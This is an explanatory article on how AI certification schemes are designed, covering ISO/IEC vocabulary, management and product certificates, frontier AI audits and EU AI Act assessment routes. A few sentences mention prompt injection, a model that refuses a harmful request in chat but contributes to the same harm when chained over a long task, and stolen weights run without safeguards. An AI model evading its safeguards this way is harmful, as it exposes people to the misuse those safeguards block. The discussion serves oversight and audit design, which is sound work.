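# How certification schemes for AI systems are designed: submission, evaluation, levels and appeals

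## What a certification scheme for AI is and who takes part

A certification scheme for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of rules under which an outside body checks whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated requirements and, if so, issues a certificate. Certification is new in AI but much older in aviation, medical devices and cybersecurity. The first international standard for managing AI, the basis for many of today's certificates, appeared in 2023, and the European Union's main rules for high-risk AI do not apply until December 2027. Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which usually publish standards on this subject together.

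### Why buyers want an outside check

A company that wants software to screen job applications can watch a demonstration and read the seller's brochure. The seller knows far more, including what data the developers trained the system on, how it performed in internal tests, which groups of applicants it misjudged and whether anyone fixed the fault. Economists call this information asymmetry. The buyer may buy a bad system. The careful seller loses too, because testing costs money and buyers who can't tell a tested product from an untested one have no reason to pay more for it. A written assurance from the seller helps little, because a careless competitor can write the same one.

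In certification, someone with no stake in the sale gets access to the system and the seller's records and examines them. Many buyers can then rely on one finding instead of each examining the system themselves, which plenty of them could not do. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) that independent checkers matter especially to firms without the necessary skills in house. AI assurance is the wider business of measuring and reporting how far AI systems deserve trust. The department counted over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and estimated that they contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of that market.

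A buyer who could not judge the screening software must still judge the certifier, and may know just as little about certifiers. Accreditation and impartiality rules exist largely to give buyers some reason to trust the certifier.

### The basic terms

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard numbered ISO/IEC 17000, defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, detailed or general, and it can appear in a law, a standard or a technical specification. The definition doesn't restrict who carries out the assessment or how, so testing, inspection and auditing all count. An assessment can also show that requirements are not fulfilled. The requirements must be written down, so nobody can assess whether an AI system is "safe" in this sense until somebody has stated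 what safety consists of.

The thing under assessment is the object, which may be a product, a service, a process, a management system or a whole organisation. ISO/IEC sort assessments by the assessor's relation to that object:

- In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the object, or is the object, does the checking. A developer that tests its own model is a first party. If it hires a consultant who works on its behalf and under its control, the assessment is still first-party.
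- In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the object, as when a bank audits the supplier of a fraud-detection model before buying. The category is wider than it sounds, because ISO/IEC also place consumer groups in it, and regulators that apply product law to protect consumers and the public.
- In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

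An assessor who finds that the requirements are met can issue a statement saying so, which ISO/IEC call attestation. First-party attestation is called a declaration and third-party attestation is called certification, while second-party attestation has no special name. A company that tests its own chatbot and publishes the results has therefore made a declaration, not a certification, even if the tests were thorough.

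Accreditation is also a third-party attestation, but it applies to the assessor. An accreditation body examines a certification body or laboratory and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a certification body can be accredited but an AI system cannot, although people often use "accredited" and "certified" interchangeably.

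ISO/IEC distinguish independence, which is freedom from another party's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. The distinction matters because a certifier that no applicant controls may still want an applicant's repeat business, which could bias its decision.

A certification scheme builds on a standard's requirements by specifying which objects it covers, which requirements apply to them and how they are assessed. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) places certification at the end of a chain that starts with law. In its fairness example, a law requires AI systems to be fair, a standard defines what fairness requires, a procedure sets out how to assess it, tools measure it, and a certifier confirms the result. Agarwal and Nene point out that laws such as the EU AI Act may call for an assessment without specifying methods or benchmarks.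 If the layers between law and certification don't supply them either, two certifiers can use different methods and reach different results for the same system under the same law.

### The parties and what they want

The scheme owner writes and maintains the rules. A government authority, a trade association or a certification body can own a scheme, and the owner need not operate it. Owners want companies to join and the public to trust the certificates, but these aims can conflict because strict rules make a certificate both more credible and more expensive to get. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a series from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, draws on older schemes in other sectors to describe who joins. Some companies seek certification because of their values or to set their brand apart. A larger middle group needs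 an appeal to self-interest, and the least engaged may need rules imposed on them.

The applicant is usually the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It wants a certificate that customers recognise, at a predictable cost. BSI, the British standards body, invited comments on the standards proposal *ISO/IEC NP 26741*, which describes companies as unsure which features of a system they must document and how to satisfy several schemes at once.

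The certification body examines the applicant's case and issues the certificate. It needs paying customers, a reputation for rigour and a stable way to describe what it examines. According to a proposal published by BSI, descriptions of AI systems now vary in structure, wording and detail, which makes it harder to plan an assessment or compare results between certifiers.

A laboratory may carry out the tests. It measures particular characteristics of the system by a fixed procedure and sends the results to the certification body, which decides on certification. The laboratory wants test methods clear enough that another laboratory would get the same figures.

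The accreditation body checks the certifiers and laboratories. Many countries have a national one, such as UKAS in Britain or DAkkS in Germany, though ISO/IEC note that an accreditation body can also get its authority from contracts, market acceptance or a scheme owner. An accreditation body wants other countries and regulators to accept its accreditations, and accrediting an incompetent certifier puts that acceptance at risk.

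The buyer wants to avoid paying for its own checks and to know whether the system suits its intended use. A certificate may be less useful for this than the buyer hopes, because the examiner assessed the system for the use the applicant described, which may differ from the buyer's.

People on whom others use the system, such as job applicants, patients and passers-by in front of a camera, want protection from harm and somewhere to complain. RTAU held that consumers and affected users "can make or break" a scheme, and cited sustainability labels that achieved little because shoppers did not recognise them. This argument is convincing for people who choose what they buy, but a rejected job applicant did not choose the screening software and will probably never see its certificate, so market pressure does little for them. Their interests count only if the scheme owner or the legislator has written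 them into the requirements, which is a good reason to follow RTAU's advice and involve such people in designing and running schemes.

### From application to surveillance

Suppose the maker of the screening software wants a certificate. It applies to a certification body, identifies the system and its intended use, and submits documentation. If the certification body decides it can take the case, the two sign an agreement. Evaluators then carry out an examination, in which they may run tests, read records and interview staff. If they find that a requirement has not been met, they record a nonconformity, which schemes usually grade as minor or major, and the applicant normally has a set time to correct it.

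A review follows, which ISO/IEC 17000 describes as considering the results of the examination and whether it was suitable, adequate and effective. A reviewer can therefore send a case back even if the software passed every test, for instance because the evaluators tried it only on applications in English and the maker sells it across Europe. Based on the review, the certification body decides whether the applicant has demonstrated that the requirements are met. If so, it issues the certificate. It then begins surveillance, repeating some of the checks to establish whether the certificate can stay valid. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the holder no longer meets the requirements.

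The later steps of this outline come from the vocabulary standard. The earlier ones, from application to planning, come from ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), an early working draft of guidance for AI schemes from June 2024. Its list of steps may have changed since then.

The names of the steps vary between schemes. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, divides CertifAIEd, its scheme for AI products, into four phases. First, in an enquiry phase, the parties agree on the scope. Second, in "ethics profiling", they identify the product's ethical risks and use these to decide which criteria apply, so two applicants may face different requirements. Third, the product is assessed against those criteria. Fourth, an authorised certifier independently reviews the evidence and reports on each criterion. A product that passes receives a certificate and a mark, and is listed in a public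 registry.

### The kinds of scheme in use

Some assessments are compulsory. The main example is the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Depending on the system, the provider either assesses conformity itself or goes to a notified body, a certification body that an EU member state has designated for assessments under product law. Only the notified body's work is certification in the ISO/IEC sense. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and, as the National Law Review reported, postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices, Leaseurope, the European leasing federation, gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

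Voluntary certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 apply to organisations. The 2023 standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the documented policies, roles and processes by which an organisation governs how it develops, supplies or uses AI. Lagonsin (2026), in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, reported a typical case. Auditors examined the biometric access-control company's policies, lines of accountability, risk controls and oversight for the AI in several product lines. The certificate did not cover how accurately Suprema's readers recognise faces, and standards drafters disagree about how much weight such certificates should carry in assessing a particular system. Separate bodies usually fill the different roles in these schemes. In Japan, according to ISMS-AC's *Overview of the AIMS conformity assessment scheme*, certification bodies audit the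 organisations, other bodies certify individual auditors, and ISMS-AC accredits the certification bodies but does not certify organisations itself.

Another group of voluntary schemes covers products or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in other software). This group includes CertifAIEd and AIUC-1. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched AIUC-1 in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas, including defences against prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. AIUC retests agents every quarter between annual audits.

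AIUC-1 involves unusually few organisations. AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certificate holders qualify for. Outside firms audit the applicant's policies and operational controls. Schellman, an American audit firm, was the first, and BSI, which publishes standards and certifies companies, offers the same service in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. National bodies accredit both firms for their ISO/IEC 42001 work, but AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. Zeltser concludes that the scheme's claim to be a standard rests on AIUC's own authority.

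Public bodies also write product schemes. Agarwal and Nene cite a 2023 standard from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre that includes a process for assessing, rating and certifying the fairness of AI systems.

### ISO/IEC 42007, the guidance for scheme designers

Designers of these schemes have had general international guidance in the standard ISO/IEC 17067, but none specific to AI. ISO/IEC 42007 should provide it. ISO describes the document as a high-level framework and guidance for developing and operating conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, including certification schemes. DAkkS, which employs the project's manager, says it will supplement ISO/IEC 17067 by showing scheme owners how to build the particular demands of AI into their rules.

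The guidance, ISO/IEC 42007, is not yet final. A ballot on the committee draft opened on 20 November 2025, according to *ISO/IEC CD 42007*, the project page of the Serbian standards institute (ISS). A draft international standard followed in August 2026, and *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of the German standards institute (DIN), lists 3 November 2026 as the end of the public enquiry. Before the committee-draft stage, DAkkS expected publication in late 2027.

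The June 2024 ISO/IEC working draft gives some idea of the content, but it is an early text and the committee may have changed any part of it since. Several clauses, including the one on appeals, contained only notes to the drafters. The fuller clauses covered the scheme owner's decisions about which AI systems to cover, which requirements to set, which examination methods to use and who may apply them. The draft listed 25 properties that a scheme might examine, from accuracy to verifiability. Some commentators objected that evaluating a system for all of them would take too long. The drafters replied that they expected owners to pick a few, and that a property would probably be removed from the list if nobody could express it as a requirement that an examiner can check.

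The same early draft discouraged owners from starting a new scheme where an existing one would be adequate. Overlapping certificates can confuse the users of AI systems, and the cost of obtaining and keeping several can shut companies out of a market. Governments, industry bodies and private companies could still start new schemes, because the drafters planned a guidance document without mandatory requirements.

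According to the proposal for ISO/IEC NP 26741, ISO/IEC 42007 does not define how to describe the AI system under assessment, which is needed at the start of the process. The proposed companion standard would set the minimum contents of that description, such as the system's boundaries, intended purpose and operating conditions.

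## What is certified: the system, the management process or the company

The maker of the job-screening software could ask a certification body to examine the software itself, the procedures the company uses to build and monitor its software, or the whole company, including its unreleased models and server security. These examinations use different evidence, and a company can pass one and fail another. A scheme owner therefore has to decide what a certificate covers, called the object of certification, before writing most of the other rules.

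CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from two European standards bodies, repeats the ISO/IEC definition of an object, which allows almost anything. Besides products and organisations, an object can be a set of data, a design, a person, a claim, or any combination of these. Because a claim is a separate object from the product it describes, a certifier could confirm only its maker's claim that the screening software ranks men and women with equal accuracy. Most of the argument in AI, however, concerns systems, management systems and companies, and whether a scheme should combine them.

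### The case for certifying the system

ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), the proposal that led to ISO/IEC 42007, treats an AI system as a new kind of intangible product, which customers may get through a subscription. Product certification covers a specific system, not the organisation behind it. This suits buyers, who usually choose between systems. The EU AI Act also targets individual systems, as noted in an industry group's guide, the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*.

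It can be hard to determine where a system ends. The proposed companion standard ISO/IEC 26741, *Framework for describing AI systems as object of conformity assessment*, notes that AI systems range from a single application built on one model to components within a longer chain of software. The screening software might consist of a program that extracts text from CVs, a model that ranks the applicants and a screen that shows recruiters the ranking. If the first program garbles CVs in an unusual format, qualified applicants are ranked lower even though the ranking model works as designed. A certificate for the ranking model alone would be accurate but of little use to those applicants.

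The June 2024 working draft of ISO/IEC 42007 asked scheme owners for a process that identifies the system unambiguously. The owner can name the eligible systems, for instance by citing a standard, or let applicants identify their own system within the scheme's limits. In either case, the description should cover the system's objectives and intended use, the life cycle stages under examination, its inputs and outputs, and the properties that the evaluators will assess. If the scheme allows certification of components, the description has to name those too. Outputs matter because the risk depends on how people use them. A ranking that a recruiter may ignore carries less risk than one that triggers automatic rejections, so it may call for a different examination.

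### What a management certificate covers

Certifying the management system avoids part of this difficulty, because what is certified stays the same when the software changes. One audit can also cover the processes behind many products. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 was already well underway when ISO/IEC proposed their guidance in 2024. Companies that already follow the ISO standards for quality or information security can adopt ISO/IEC 42001 more easily because, as the AIQI Consortium notes, the standards share a common clause structure.

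An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no direct information about how a particular system performs, because auditors examine the company's process for managing AI. Suppose the screening company's policy requires a bias test before each release and limits how far error rates may differ between groups. Auditors can check that staff ran the test, recorded the result and referred any failure to a manager. They may question a very lax limit, but the standard sets no limit of its own. The company can therefore follow its procedure and still release software that misjudges one group far more often than another. The certificate also would not help a buyer choose between two of the company's products, even if one worked much better.

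The rules on who can hold a certificate widen the gap. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services involving AI, according to ISO/IEC, so the holder may have bought all its AI from another organisation. The AIQI Consortium's guide adds that the certified organisation can be a single department of a larger one. A newly formed business may qualify before it is fully operational if it can show that it has suitable policies, procedures and governance structures. Its certificate could be correct while the business had no customers and no record of how its AI behaves in use.

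The certificate is still indirect evidence about the products. A company that looks for faults, assigns someone to fix them and keeps records seems more likely to catch a biased release than one that does none of this. The certificate does not show how much more likely, which would have to be measured separately.

### The drafters' dispute over joint certification

The working draft of ISO/IEC 42007 proposed "joint certification", in which a scheme would certify both the AI system as a product and a management system under ISO/IEC 42001. People in the field disagreed about the idea, and ISO/IEC recorded four of their views in the drafting notes.

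Supporters thought the strongest basis for trust was to certify both the AI system and the management system of the organisation that develops, provides or uses it. One certification body would certify the AI system under the rules for product certifiers, and the management system would receive its own certificate under the rules for management system certifiers.

Others thought the idea was sound but not new. Many long-standing product schemes already assess the maker's management system as part of certification, so they argued that a new label would only confuse the market. The drafters replied that they could drop the label but wanted to keep a substantive difference. Ordinary product schemes may simply accept that the supplier holds a management certificate, whereas evaluators in a joint scheme would examine the specific controls in the management standard much more closely and use them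 in evaluating the product.

A more hostile group of commentators wanted schemes to concentrate on the AI system and not to rely on management system requirements at all. An organisation that implements a management system defines its own objectives and carries out its own risk assessment, so the result may fall short of what other people would accept.

The remaining objection was that the draft gave ISO/IEC 42001 too much prominence, particularly given the EU AI Act and the European Commission's request for standards to support it, and that including joint certification would make a framework meant to be general less flexible. In response, the drafters pointed to countries that have no AI regulation and differ widely in economic and technical development, where the first schemes would probably be voluntary.

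The most serious of these complaints is that applicants choose their own objectives, and it is valid for a management certificate that stands alone. It applies less to a combined scheme, because the scheme owner can set requirements for the system that the applicant cannot relax. The draft also suggested that scheme owners could use the controls listed in an annex to ISO/IEC 42001 as requirements when assessing a system, which would leave the applicant less room to choose.

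### Why one examination may not be enough

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for examining both that does not depend on ISO/IEC 42001. Its four authors work for DAkkS, the German accreditation body, but write in their own names. According to DAkkS, Susanne Kuch also manages the ISO/IEC 42007 project.

The argument for examining an organisation's processes rests on two features of many AI systems. Some systems keep learning in use, so their behaviour can change and their performance can decline after the examination. Others are black boxes, meaning nobody can adequately predict what they will do by inspecting them. In either case, a one-time examination of the system is inconclusive. The outcome then depends on how the organisation responds to changed behaviour and unforeseen events, which evaluators can learn only by examining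 its processes.

Screening software that learns from recruiters' decisions is a plausible example. If recruiters mostly interview the people it ranks highly, its new training data increasingly reflect its own earlier rankings, and a small bias at the time of certification could grow with each round of training. Jacobs and colleagues mention that procedures designed to catch faults in physical production might miss skewed feedback loops of this kind.

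Assessing the management process alone is not enough either. It becomes clear only over time, and under real operating conditions, whether a company follows its written procedures and whether a changing system still meets the requirements. The paper therefore calls for continuing surveillance as well as an assessment of both the system and the management process.

This reasoning is convincing for systems that change or are hard to inspect. It is weaker for a fixed model with a narrow task, where a buyer may learn most of what they want to know from a thorough test. The article is also a legal analysis, with no measurements of how often audits of a company's processes detect a deteriorating system. Still, the AI Act contains a procedure that uses the same combination. Under *Annex VII*, which the European Commission has published online, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management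 system, which covers the design, development and testing of AI systems, and examines the technical documentation of the specific system. The annex also provides for surveillance of the quality management system after approval.

The law specifies some of what this quality management system must contain, which partly answers the complaint that companies choose their own objectives. For example, the quality management system must include arrangements for monitoring the AI system once it is on the market, so a notified body that checks these arrangements also sees how the AI system behaves when customers use it.

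However, few stand-alone systems have to go through the procedure. Jacobs and colleagues explain that it is compulsory mainly for biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied harmonised standards (European standards that give a legal presumption of conformity) or equivalent specifications. Providers of high-risk systems for hiring, education and most other listed uses do the assessment themselves, without a notified body. So for the screening software, an outside examination of either the system or the processes would be voluntary.

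### Article 43(3) before and after amendment

The dispute over what to certify had direct legal consequences for AI inside products such as machinery, lifts and medical devices. Each of these products has its own EU law and assessment procedures, and Article 43(3) of the AI Act determines how an assessment of the AI fits into those procedures.

In the original version, the provider followed the procedure in the product's own law, and the notified body also had to examine the AI system's technical documentation and could test the system. The article did not add an assessment of the quality management system, so whether one was required depended on the product law, and several of the standard procedures in those laws do not include one. For instance, a notified body could examine the design of a machine with an AI safety component without examining the maker's processes for monitoring and correcting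 that component.

In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to close this gap by adding an assessment of the quality management system, but it also deleted the sentence about technical documentation and tests. Jacobs and colleagues saw that this would create the opposite gap. Makers of certain machines, pleasure boats and radio equipment can choose a procedure called full quality assurance, in which the notified body assesses the maker's quality system. Without that sentence, the notified body would have had no duty under this procedure to test or inspect the AI system itself.

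The legislators did not adopt the deletion. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the assessment must cover the quality management system, and the Annex VII points on technical documentation, tests and surveillance also apply.

| Version of Article 43(3) | Quality management system | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act, 2024 | Only if the product's own law requires it | Technical documentation, with possible tests |
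| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Yes | Only if the product's own law requires it |
| Regulation 2026/1744, July 2026 | Yes, followed by surveillance | Technical documentation, with possible tests |

The journal accepted the article by Jacobs and colleagues in March 2026 and published it on 17 July. The regulation is dated 8 July and was officially published a week after the article. The article's criticism therefore applies to the proposal, not to the law now in force.

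The adopted text meets their main demand but does not guarantee a hands-on test of every system. The notified body must examine documents about the system and may then test it. Some product laws also let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. The manufacturer keeps that option when the product contains high-risk AI, provided it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. It can then avoid a notified body altogether, so no outsider has to examine the system or the processes. The option depends on standards whose preparation has been delayed, as the European Union acknowledges in the same regulation.

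Unlike Jacobs and colleagues, the regulation's preamble explains the new wording as a technical correction that aligns the assessment with obligations providers already had. The regulation also lets providers build the AI requirements into the quality management system they already run under product law, so a medical device maker does not have to set up a second one.

### The case for examining the whole company

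Even a scheme that examines a system and the processes behind it may miss risks elsewhere in the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI, the company as a whole is the most important thing to examine. They propose audits by independent experts with secure access to non-public information. These audits produce a report, not necessarily a certificate, but auditors face the same choice as certifiers about what to examine.

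Their main concern is what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor reaches a correct finding about one part of a company and then wrongly treats it as a description of the company's overall risk. They describe four ways this can happen.

Portfolio blindness occurs when an auditor examines only the most visible or best-behaved of a developer's systems. A developer may run a well-controlled public chatbot alongside research models, preview versions for business partners, versions customised for clients, and internal tools with wider permissions than the chatbot. The auditor may correctly approve the chatbot and still miss a greater danger in an internal tool.

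Configuration drift occurs when the deployed system differs from the one the auditor examined, even though the underlying model is the same. The developer might connect the model to a new tool, relax a filter, or send some users' requests to a different model at busy times. Any of these changes can make misuse or failure more likely. The same problem arises if the auditor tests a trial set-up and assumes that customers get the same one.

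A system built from safe parts can also be unsafe, a problem Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety and security. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in a chat window but contribute to the same harm when other software chains together many of its actions over a long task. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk in a product with strong controls, so testing the model alone would make the product look less safe than it is.

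The remaining error concerns what an auditor includes when examining security. A company may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but store the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) on poorly protected servers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without those safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two leading AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

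To avoid these errors, they want lead auditors to combine evidence about a company's models and systems, computing hardware and governance. The hardware matters partly because a large, unannounced training run could greatly increase the company's risk. A company that can't account for how it uses its computers may not fully understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead the auditor. Governance evidence, such as who wrote a safety document and under what pressure, helps the auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence.

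Some of the four errors support company-wide examination better than others. A system certificate can deal with unsafe combinations if the evaluators test the complete product instead of the bare model. It can also deal with much of configuration drift if it names the configuration and somebody checks that it stays in place, and Brundage and colleagues themselves prescribe continuous monitoring for this. But a scheme has to examine the company to find a dangerous model used only internally, or weak protection of weights held elsewhere, because examining one product will not reveal either, however well it is done.

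### Cost and usefulness to the buyer

Two objections to company-wide audits are that they cost too much and that they tell a buyer little about any one product. Brundage and colleagues largely concede the first. Their more demanding audits take more of the auditors' and the company's time and require wider access to sensitive information. The lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels focuses on a particular system and typically takes from a few weeks to a few months, while broader audits take at least several months and can last years. They give no prices, and they write that auditing in the full form they propose did not yet exist, so there is little experience to base a cost estimate on.

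The expense is easier to justify for the companies the proposal covers than for most applicants. The proposal is limited to developers whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best available, and the depth of an audit would depend on its cost and the consequences of a wrong result. For a firm with one screening product and a dozen staff, examining the product and the processes behind it would already cover most of the company. A separate company-wide audit would add expense but probably little information.

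The objection about buyers is stronger. An employer wants to know whether the screening software works on applications like the ones it receives. A favourable finding about the developer's overall security and decision-making can't establish that, because a company can control its most serious risks well and still sell a mediocre product.

A buyer may still benefit indirectly from a company-wide audit. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models, and they cite an underwriting standard proposed by AIUC, where two of the paper's authors work. If the screening software runs on a large developer's model, its maker also depends on how that developer handles changes and security, which the maker cannot examine itself. But the audit mainly benefits those who bear the risk of the company's activities without choosing among its products, including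 governments, investors and the public. For them it can supplement a product certificate, but it is a poor substitute for one when an employer is deciding what to buy.

### Writing the scope statement

Whatever the object, the certificate has to identify it precisely enough that readers do not mistake it for something larger. This is the job of the scope statement, the part of a certificate that describes what the certification body examined and for what use. An annex to the June 2024 working draft lists what a certificate for an AI system can include. The items from ISO/IEC fall into these groups:

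- the certificate's number, the scheme, the scheme owner and the requirements that the system meets, with their dates of publication;
- the name and unique identifier of the AI system, and the name and contact details of its owner, provider or user;
- the system's purpose, intended users and intended uses and, where relevant, those for which it is not intended, including limits to certain places or groups of people;
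- the organisation and person issuing the certificate, their contact details and an authorised signature or its legal equivalent;
- the dates of issue and expiry, any period of validity, and the date by which any further assessment must be complete for the certificate to stay valid;
- where applicable, the bodies that carried out the assessment, with their contact details and their accreditation or recognition status.

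The annex's list was unfinished and ended with a blank item. Elsewhere, the draft expected certificates to state the life-cycle stages assessed and to allow reference to the jurisdictions and regulations against which evaluators assessed the system. The annex listed neither of these, and it also omitted the properties evaluated, which the draft treated as part of identifying the system. A scheme owner should add all three. There is also good reason to include the version and main settings, because a system's configuration can change many times while its product name stays the same.

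"AI-powered recruitment solutions" would be a poor scope statement, because it could cover every product the company sells now or later. A better one for the screening software might read:

> This certificate covers version 3.2 of the applicant-ranking system with default settings, which consists of the CV reader, the ranking model and the recruiter's screen. The system is for trained recruiters in Ireland and Germany who use it to rank applications in English or German for office jobs. It is not for rejecting applicants automatically. The examination covered accuracy and fairness between women and men, from design to release. It did not cover filters that customers add or the security of the maker's servers.

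The exclusions matter as much as the rest because they let an employer in France, or one that wants automatic rejections, see that the evaluators did not examine its case. The draft also called for scheme owners to have a process for clearly communicating risks, limitations and prohibitions to users, so a certificate kept on file in the maker's office would not be enough.

A management system certificate should instead name the legal entity and the departments covered, and specify whether they develop, supply or only use AI. If it lists products, it should state that the auditors examined the processes behind them and did not certify the products themselves. Brundage and colleagues want the findings of a company-wide audit to set out the assumptions under which the items examined represent the whole company. For example, an auditor who tested two of twenty models would have to explain why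 those two represent the other eighteen.

Voting on whether to start work on proposed standard 26741 closed on 16 July 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The standard would cover only the AI-specific part of a system's description, so even if the committee completes it, scheme owners will still have to decide how to describe the ordinary software and hardware in the same product.

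## Applying for certification

Before applying, a company must find out whether the law requires an outside assessment, because that determines which bodies it can approach and what it must send them. Under the EU AI Act, the maker of job-screening software assesses the system itself. Biometric systems, which recognise people by their faces, voices or other bodily traits, are the main stand-alone systems that may need assessment by a notified body.

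Suppose a company sells face-matching software for building entry. When an employee stands in front of a camera at the door, the software compares her face with photographs of the 2,000 people on the staff list and opens the door if it finds a match. The company also plans a lobby version, which would use ceiling cameras to scan everyone who walks in and alert the guards when it recognises somebody on a list of banned visitors.

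### Whether the law requires an outside assessment

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk. One is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The annex excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as a border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph.

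In the door version, the employee makes no claim about who she is, and the software searches the whole staff list for her. Its status therefore depends on whether she is actively involved. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) place a nearly identical system, a face scanner at the entrance to a power plant, outside the definition. In the Commission's view, people are actively involved only if they take part, for instance by consciously stepping up to a sensor whose position encourages it. Telling them about the cameras is not enough. On this reading, the door version is not high-risk. The lobby version is, even if it uses the same matching model, because visitors do nothing to bring about their own identification.

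Classification is harder if the door camera also checks each face against the list of banned visitors. The European Commission puts a stadium entrance that does this outside the high-risk category, because visitors step in front of the camera to get in. Yet it would count the border gate as remote identification if the gate also searched a criminal database, although the traveller steps up to that camera too. One way to reconcile the examples is that the traveller takes part in the passport check but not in the police search. The Commission is also generous to "smart corridors", which scan people as they walk through and admit those who have registered. It treats registered visitors as active participants, but the cameras also scan unregistered people, who have not agreed to it.

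The provider makes this classification itself, and its marketing can affect the result. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose includes what the provider states in sales materials, so a brochure that recommends the door software for ceiling cameras could make it high-risk. A provider can also argue that a system on the Annex III list is exempt because it performs only a minor task, such as sorting files into fixed folders. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The door version needs no exemption because it is not on the list. Market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, can review a classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

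The guidelines are not binding and may change. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission extended its consultation on them to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. A use classed as high-risk may still be illegal. Data protection law may forbid the lobby cameras however well they perform, and the Act bans inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

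### The routes under Article 43

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who assesses a high-risk system. The routes below follow *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The dates for the amended rules come from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

| System | Procedure | Notified body | Rules apply from |
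|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric, with harmonised standards or common specifications fully applied | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | Only under Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric, in all other cases | Annex VII | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III uses, such as hiring, credit and education | Annex VI | No | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with additions from the AI Act | Depends on that law | 2 August 2028 |

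Under Annex VI, called internal control, the provider checks its quality management system against the Act, examines its technical documentation to see whether the system meets the requirements, and verifies that the development process and the monitoring after sale match that documentation. It has to prepare much the same documents as under Annex VII, but no outsider reads them before the system goes on sale. Internal control is compulsory for uses other than biometrics, so the maker of the screening software could not get an Annex VII certificate.

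A biometric provider can use internal control only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission may issue in their place. It has to go to a notified body if it applies only part of a standard, or if neither standards nor specifications exist. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the provider needs the notified body for the restricted part. If the delayed standards are still missing in December 2027 and the Commission has issued no common specifications, providers of high-risk biometric systems, including the maker of the lobby version, will need a notified body.

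Some providers of biometric systems cannot choose their assessor. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The European Union made the Commission responsible for any third-party assessment, before sale, of systems supervised by the EU's AI Office. These include many systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model.

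Since the 2026 amendment, a system that appears in Annex III and also comes under one of the listed product laws follows the product law's procedure. This could affect the maker of the lobby version, because radio equipment law is on the list and a wireless camera is radio equipment. A company that sells such cameras with the matching software built in should establish which procedure applies before it approaches anyone. The rest of this example assumes that the company sells only software, for cameras its customers already have.

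The Commission can extend all or part of Annex VII to hiring, credit and the other uses now under internal control. It would have to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity for the extra work.

### What an Annex VII application contains

The lobby version needs two linked applications, one for the company's quality management system and one for the technical documentation of the AI system. Osborne Clarke's text of Annex VII lists the contents of the application for the quality management system:

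- the provider's name and address, and those of its authorised representative if the representative applies;
- a list of the AI systems that the quality management system covers;
- the technical documentation for each of those systems;
- documentation of the quality management system itself, covering everything that Article 17 of the Act requires;
- a description of the procedures that keep the quality management system adequate and effective;
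- a written declaration that the provider has not lodged the same application with any other notified body.

The application for the AI system repeats the name, address and declaration and includes the technical documentation for that system. A company with one product therefore has little extra to send, but one with a dozen high-risk systems under the same quality management system has to supply separate documentation for each.

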